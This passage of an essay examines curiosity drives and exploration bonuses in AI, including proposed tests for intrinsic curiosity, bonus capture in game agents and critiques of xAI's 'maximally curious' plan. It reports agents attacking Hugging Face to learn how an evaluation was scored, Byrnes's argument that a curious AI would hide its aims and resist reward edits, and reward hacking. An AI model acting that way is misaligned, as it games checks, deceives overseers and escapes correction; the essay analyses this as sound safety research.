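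Even if a drive formed, a system might later replace it with a more efficient calculation, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But a system that wanted novelty for its own sake would lose something it valued by doing so, and Ngo and colleagues list preserving one's present goals among the strategies that help with almost any goal. The possibility of replacement is a much stronger objection when applied to a habit or rule of thumb, which a system could drop without giving up anything it wanted.

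A system with many goals would be somewhere in between. If novelty were one of its 200 goals, it might explore less to advance the other 199, but it would not need to remove its desire for novelty. Similarly, a person who loves puzzles may give them up during a busy month.

### Why behaviour is hard to interpret

Useful exploration looks the same whether a system wants information as a means or as an end. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation was scored. A system that valued understanding for its own sake might do this, but so might one that cared only about passing, because knowing how the scorer worked could help it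 pass.

Better evidence would come from a test in which an agent has to give up something to get useless information. The test could be modeled on the experiments in which monkeys gave up water for early news.

### A price for useless knowledge

Suppose a language-model agent solves puzzles for points. After it submits each answer, the experimenter offers to reveal the hidden rule behind that puzzle in exchange for 5 points. Each puzzle uses a new, unrelated rule, so over many rounds the agent can learn that knowing an old rule never helps. An agent that wants information only as a means should then stop accepting the offer, while one that wants to understand the puzzles for their own sake should still accept it sometimes. The experimenter can ask for more points to measure how much the agent values the knowledge.

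The experimenter also has to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit of accepting whatever is on offer. Offering the agent other things for the same 5 points can help. The table shows what four kinds of agent should buy, assuming that each knows what it is being offered and is willing to spend 5 points on something it wants.

| Offer for 5 points | Wants only points | Accepts any offer from habit | Wants novelty | Wants understanding |
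|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule behind the last puzzle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new page of random letters | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A page it has already read | No | Yes | No | No |
| A clue worth 20 points in the next puzzle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clue tests whether the agent cares about points and can judge when information is worth what the agent gives up for it. The random letters, like a noisy TV, are always new but contain nothing to understand, so they separate a desire for anything new from a desire to understand.

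The greatest difficulty is making sure the agent believes the old rules are useless. An agent that wants only points would still spend 5 points to learn an old rule if it thought the rule had more than a 25% chance of returning and that knowing it would then earn 20 points. The experimenter can deal with this by varying how much a rule would be worth if it returned. As that amount falls to zero, an agent that wants only points should stop buying rules, while one that wants to understand should continue.

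A model might also buy the rule because it is playing a curious person, or because it infers that the experimenter would like it to. Changing the instructions would help test this. If a model buys rules when its instructions describe a keen scientist but not when they describe a bored clerk, its curiosity probably comes from the role. But some models may play the keen scientist by default, which could be hard to distinguish in practice from having the drive.

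Running the test at several stages of training could show where a drive came from. If the model already bought useless rules when it had only been trained to predict text, it probably picked up the tendency from human writing. If the purchases began during later training on many tasks, the drive more likely started as a habit of exploration that became a goal.

### Studies that come close

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, show that researchers can run experiments of this general kind. They asked each Anthropic model they studied what it would like to talk about, using three versions of the question 100 times each, and picked out the most common topics. They then let the model move around a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems,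 repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

After a period of free exploration, Tagliabue and Dung attached costs and rewards to the models' choices. The models' stated preferences generally matched their choices, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. Tagliabue and Dung remain unsure whether their methods measure a model's welfare, which was their main interest, but they think the results can also be read simply as a measure of behavioural preferences.

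The experiment does not test for curiosity, because the model had already seen part of what each room contained. Tagliabue and Dung wanted it to choose between options it knew, so each session began with a tour of all four rooms in which it read the first 25 words of every letter. A model that returns to its favourite room may therefore like the topic without wanting to learn anything new. The design would be much closer to the test with puzzles if it had a fifth room with sealed letters, which the model would have to pay to open and could not use afterwards.

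Tagliabue and Dung cite Anthropic's 2025 research on the welfare of its Claude 4 models, which described a "spiritual bliss attractor state", a theme towards which conversations repeatedly drifted. Returning to a subject is some evidence of a preference, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is if the model gives up nothing by returning.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to separate means from ends in what models say they value. It uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. In one, the first situation leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. With the good outcome set at 1 and the bad one at 0, a model that values the situations purely as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. The paper finds that models' ratings increasingly fit this pattern, which suggests that they value some situations for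 what they lead to.

A researcher could adapt this to curiosity by giving both situations a 70% chance of the good outcome. One situation would also include a discovery that has no effect on what follows. A model that values knowledge only as a means should rate both at 0.7. If the model rates the situation with the discovery higher, that would suggest it also values knowledge for its own sake, though the researcher would still have to check whether the model gives up anything to get that knowledge.

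## What bonus capture in small agents implies for advanced AI

An agent that walks back and forth through a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge harms nobody, and its designers can fix the behavior by changing the bonus. Steven Byrnes thinks a similar fault in a much more capable system could be fatal. In *The technical alignment problem*, he imagines an AI so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits.

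What counts as a source of novelty depends partly on the learner's ability. The digits of π look like random noise to a small network. A system that can do mathematics might keep discovering facts about them, so even a bonus that ignores noise could reward it for continuing to study them.

### Byrnes's case for alarm

Byrnes is writing about a future AI that learns as he thinks the brain does, mostly from scratch and with the help of built-in rewards. His argument has four premises:

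1. Such a system needs a curiosity drive to become capable, so programmers will give it one.
2. The drive rewards novelty whether or not novelty serves what people want, so the two can conflict.
3. A system that plans far ahead and wants novelty will foresee that programmers may edit its drive, and that it would then get less novelty.
4. A capable enough system can prevent the edit, for example by hiding what it wants until the programmers can no longer interfere.

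He concludes that the usual fix, in which programmers watch the agent and edit its reward, will eventually fail, perhaps irreversibly.

The experiments on small agents directly support the second premise but only partly support the first. The agent in the Doom maze needed help to find the distant vest, but that help didn't have to be curiosity. Byrnes thinks programmers could switch the drive off once a system is intelligent enough, so the danger arises mainly if they wait too long.

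The third premise is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful. An AI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to study π both have a reason to avoid being reprogrammed to want something else, because they would then be less likely to achieve their current goals. But Byrnes says this reasoning applies mainly to systems with preferences about the distant future, weeks or months ahead. The small agents had no such preferences. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 0.00004 times as much as an immediate one, so such an agent would gain almost nothing by protecting its future bonus even if it knew how.

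No experiment on a curious game-playing agent supports the fourth premise. Byrnes defends it on the grounds that planning well includes anticipating obstacles, and a programmer about to edit the agent's code is an obstacle. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that misbehaviour will be harder to catch as models develop situational awareness, which includes knowing that people are training them and what those people check for.

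A system might have a reason to resist and the ability to try, yet still accept the edit. Suppose it expects 100 units of novelty if it keeps its drive and 40 if it lets the programmers edit it, since useful work also brings some discoveries. If it resists and they catch it, they switch it off and it gets nothing. Resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%. Below that, the system does better to cooperate, either permanently or until it has a better chance.

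Barnett and colleagues expect developers to notice and correct problems in systems of intermediate power, but Byrnes compares an AI to people planning a coup, who tend not to act until they are fairly confident of success. Developers might then see good behaviour from one system after another until one is strong enough to win. However, real plotters often misjudge their chances, and a system of intermediate ability probably would too. Some early attempts should therefore fail where developers can see them, unless systems become good at judging their chances before they become good at anything else that would give them away.

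Bonus capture thus provides a plausible motive for the AI in Byrnes's argument, but the danger comes from long-range planning and deception, and evidence about those has to come from systems other than these small agents.

### Capture as a tuning fault

The alternative view is that capture happens when a designer sets the weight of the bonus badly. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem this way and presents a method that sets the weight automatically.

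They train two policies together. One learns from the task reward alone, while the other learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity bonus

The method compares the task reward the two policies earn. If the curious policy earns less, α goes up and the task counts for more, and if it earns more, α goes down and the bonus counts for more. With a step size of 0.01, a shortfall of 10 points would raise α by about 0.1. The aim is for curiosity never to leave the agent worse at its task than it would have been otherwise.

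Chen and colleagues tested this in a small world designed to cause capture. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch around itself. It earned 1 point for each step spent at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom held circles that moved to new random places in each episode, which kept triggering the bonus. An agent with ordinary random network distillation got distracted by the circles and did worse than an agent with no bonus. The agent with the adjustable weight did best. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

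They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games. An agent with the plain bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating one trained on the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. With the adjustable weight, the probability rose to 0.65.

A simpler remedy is to shrink the bonus on a fixed schedule, but the adjustable weight had a 0.59 probability of beating that too. In most games the agent needed less curiosity as training went on, but in some it needed more towards the end. In one of these, Carnival, the score jumped late in training as α fell. This complicates the plan to switch off curiosity in an advanced system, because the right moment may vary by task.

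The results also count against a remedy from the blog post *Goal Hijacking*, which suggested keeping the agent's policy close to a reference policy. Chen and colleagues tried a method that keeps the curious policy close to one trained on the task alone. For the games where the plain bonus beats no bonus, they scored each method relative to the agent without a bonus. The plain bonus averaged 384.57, the bonus with an adjustable weight 435.56, and the method that stays close to the task-only policy 1.54. The first two averages are very uncertain, with intervals from about 100 to over 750, but the third is far below both intervals. The task-only agent had probably learned too little in these games to be a useful reference.

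Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) found an even weaker case for bonuses in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They ran one learning algorithm with four bonuses on 60 Atari games and compared the results with ε-greedy, a simple rule under which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one. In Montezuma's Revenge, three of the bonuses brought the average score to around 5,000 points, while ε-greedy did poorly. In the other games the advantage mostly disappeared, as the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others.

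The bonuses showed little advantage even on games known for difficult exploration. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the workshop version of the study, the bonuses only matched the simple rule on five of six such games, and the simple rule did clearly better on Gravitar. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an older agent failed at them, but a better learning algorithm was enough to make progress.

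Ali Taïga and colleagues considered whether poor tuning explained the results. Researchers usually choose a bonus's settings on Montezuma's Revenge, which favours a lot of exploration. When Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned two of the bonuses on five other games instead, scores on those games improved, but the bonuses did no better than before on easy games outside those five. Training five times as long, for a billion frames, also made little difference on the hard games.

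A lower score doesn't prove capture, because an agent can lose points by exploring a little too long without ever substituting the bonus for the task. For most Atari games, the published averages fit this milder fault at least as well as they fit complete capture. This suggests that dramatic cases such as the doorway are extremes of a common and fairly minor problem.

Later work, such as the 2025 method of Forbes and colleagues, improved the remedies further, but no known bonus works equally well everywhere. Chen and colleagues found that their gains were less consistent when they replaced random network distillation with the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues.

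This research supports the tuning view for systems whose task has a reliable score. The designer of a game-playing agent can read the score, and the method needs it to adjust the weight of the curiosity bonus. But the method protects only the task reward as written. If an AI runs a hospital and its task reward counts discharged patients, the method would stop curiosity from reducing discharges, but it wouldn't stop the AI from sending sick people home. Nor would it stop the AI from doing harmful experiments on patients, as long as discharges stayed up.

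### Whether more capable agents get stuck more often

Greater capability can weaken bonus capture in some ways and strengthen it in others. A better learner gets used to its surroundings sooner, so its bonus fades sooner. It is also more likely to discover that the goal is worth more than the distraction, as some of the agents in the maze with the television eventually did. But a better explorer can reach more new places, and a system that can build things can create new things to explore, so the bonus can last longer.

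The earlier condition for finishing a task shows when the second effect outweighs the first. With a goal worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent does best to finish as long as the weighted bonus it can keep collecting is below 0.01 per step. Suppose a weak explorer runs out of new things and can sustain only 0.005 per step, while a strong one can sustain 0.02. The weak explorer does best to finish the task, while the strong one does best to wander forever. This holds even if the strong explorer can reach the goal much faster, because the distance to the goal cancels out of the condition.

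The change is abrupt. An agent that can sustain a bonus of 0.0099 should go to the goal, and one that can sustain 0.0101 should never arrive. Someone testing a series of gradually improving agents might therefore see perfect behaviour until the first failure. The tester could get some warning from the agents' value estimates, because the estimated returns for finishing and for wandering would get closer together.

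Trained agents with other faulty rewards have shown similar jumps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, who gave agents misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply. Curiosity bonuses are one way to misspecify a reward, so the same could happen with them, but these results don't show how often it would.

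In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a formal version of the worry about capability. They study objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, which they call consequentialist. With such an objective, a developer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an AI for curing it. The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people.

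One definition of catastrophe compares a robot that has an uninformed policy with one that has an uninformed reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network has an uninformed policy, so it will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen reward will competently rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

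Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nearly any fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid catastrophe at that level of capability, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what people want. For example, if a program picks pairs of clips at random and a person says which clip in each pair is better, 1,000 answers give at most 1,000 bits. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results, so more capability helps up to a point and then does harm.

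They don't discuss curiosity bonuses, but the idea of an uninformed reward fits these bonuses fairly well. A formula for novelty works the same way in a maze, a video game or a laboratory because it contains almost no information about what anybody wants there. If a designer picks the bonus weight from 16 candidates, that choice adds at most 4 bits of information. An extremely capable agent that cared mostly about the bonus would therefore be close to the second robot. If it cared mostly about the task, the danger would depend on how well the designer had specified the task.

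The theorem assumes that an agent finds the best possible policy for its objective and that the objective stays fixed. Turner's argument that reward needn't become what an agent seeks casts doubt on the first assumption for many trained systems. The second assumption doesn't hold when developers keep correcting the reward. Byrnes raises the question of whether they could keep doing so with a system that foresees correction, which the theorem doesn't settle.

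Marklund and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most known examples of reward hacking were benign. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A game-playing agent with the same motive, whatever it was, could not have broken into a company. The case shows that greater capability increases the harm an unwanted motive can do, but not that more capable systems have such motives more often.

### How far game-playing agents resemble language models

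The small agents in the bonus experiments learned from reward and from their own experience. Language models start from human writing, and Byrnes argues that their abilities still come overwhelmingly from imitating it. If Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is asked to get rid of memory leaks in a file, it could satisfy the request as written by deleting all the code. Byrnes thinks it usually doesn't because it imitates people, who seldom do that.

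Byrnes uses this difference to warn against taking comfort from well-behaved chatbots. He says language models and reinforcement learning agents are such different algorithms that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. By the same reasoning, it is hard to extrapolate from a captured game-playing agent to a language model.

But after imitation training, developers train models further on rewards, including rewards learned from people's preferences. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that models trained this way frequently exploit flaws in the learned reward by producing text that scores very highly but that human raters judge to be bad. Marklund and colleagues likewise apply their results to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The game-playing agents become more relevant as more of a model's ability comes from being rewarded for outcomes.

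Byrnes doesn't expect developers to stay with imitation for safety, because he thinks imitation limits what a system can work out beyond what people already know. He also argues that a company whose AI has no preferences about future outcomes would lose to a less cautious competitor whose AI has them.

Developers can also add a curiosity bonus to a language model's training, but such a bonus is easy to design badly for text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. If the bonus were based on how often the model had written each exact sequence, random text would always look new, just as static does to an agent that counts raw images.

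Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and a bonus of 0.1 points for strange text, whether or not it is correct. An ordinary attempt earns no bonus, so if it solves the problem with probability p, it earns p points on average. Strange text therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.1. Training would leave the model's answers to easy problems unchanged but push it towards nonsense on the hardest ones, which are the problems the developer added the bonus for.

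A developer could give the bonus only for correct answers that use an unfamiliar method. The model would then get no bonus for nonsense, but also no help with problems it had never solved. The developer could instead penalize the model for departing too far from its original way of writing. This would discourage random text, but it may also suppress useful exploration, as staying close to the task-only policy apparently did in the Atari games.

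Accumulating bonuses become a problem again in longer tasks. If an agent can take 200 steps and each earns a bonus of 0.01, the bonuses add up to 2 points, while finishing the task earns 1. An agent that could finish after 20 steps would earn 1.2 if it did, and 2 if it explored until its time ran out. Unlike the model that writes nonsense, this agent might spend all its time reading real documents and learning from them, so it would look diligent to anyone reviewing its work.

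The search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* provides little evidence for or against capture. The version with an exploration bonus gained less, but this could be due to distraction or to its shorter training. A better test would train both versions to the end and report the task reward and the bonus separately. If capture occurred, the bonus would rise while the task reward fell, most likely on the hardest problems or the longest tasks.

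### The hope that a curious AI would be safe

When Elon Musk presented his new company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. NBC San Diego reported that he planned to train an AI to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" rather than program morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids together.

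Elon Musk's argument needs three premises. The AI must really want to understand the universe, it must find people more interesting than whatever could replace them, and it must treat people well because it finds them interesting. Scott Alexander disputes all three in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations.

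Alexander disputes the second premise because even an AI that began by studying happy people would eventually know a great deal about them and want to study something else. Most curiosity bonuses similarly fade with familiarity. That suits a game-playing agent, which has to leave familiar rooms, but Musk needs an AI that never loses interest in people.

A defender of Musk's plan could answer that people, unlike a room, keep inventing things, so there is always more to learn about them, and an AI that destroyed a civilization could never study it again. Leaving the Earth alone would also mean giving up only a small part of the solar system's resources. These points give a curious AI some reason to preserve people, but a zoo or a detailed record might satisfy it just as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, healthy and free people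 are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal.

The first premise depends on developers knowing how to make an AI want to understand the universe. Alexander imagines them rewarding every action that seems curious. The AI finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test. But it may have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may value complexity by a measure on which random noise scores higher than people. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something boring than by anything people would call interesting.

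The experiments on small agents support his last point, since static, a doorway and a moving skull each kept some curiosity bonus high. Researchers noticed the doorway and the skull only after an agent had found them, and could then change the bonus. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post about xAI's plan, concludes that maximal curiosity would be about as hard to instil as human values and wouldn't produce a good outcome even if instilled.

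Byrnes also thinks a curiosity drive makes an AI less safe. He would tolerate one only early in training, whereas Musk would make curiosity the AI's main purpose. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk still believed AI would "most likely" be good for mankind.

Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole plan for making it safe. But if curiosity is only one of the AI's goals, developers have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the others, which is the same problem as setting the bonus weight. He would prefer an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be maximally curious would have no reason to obey the order to stop.
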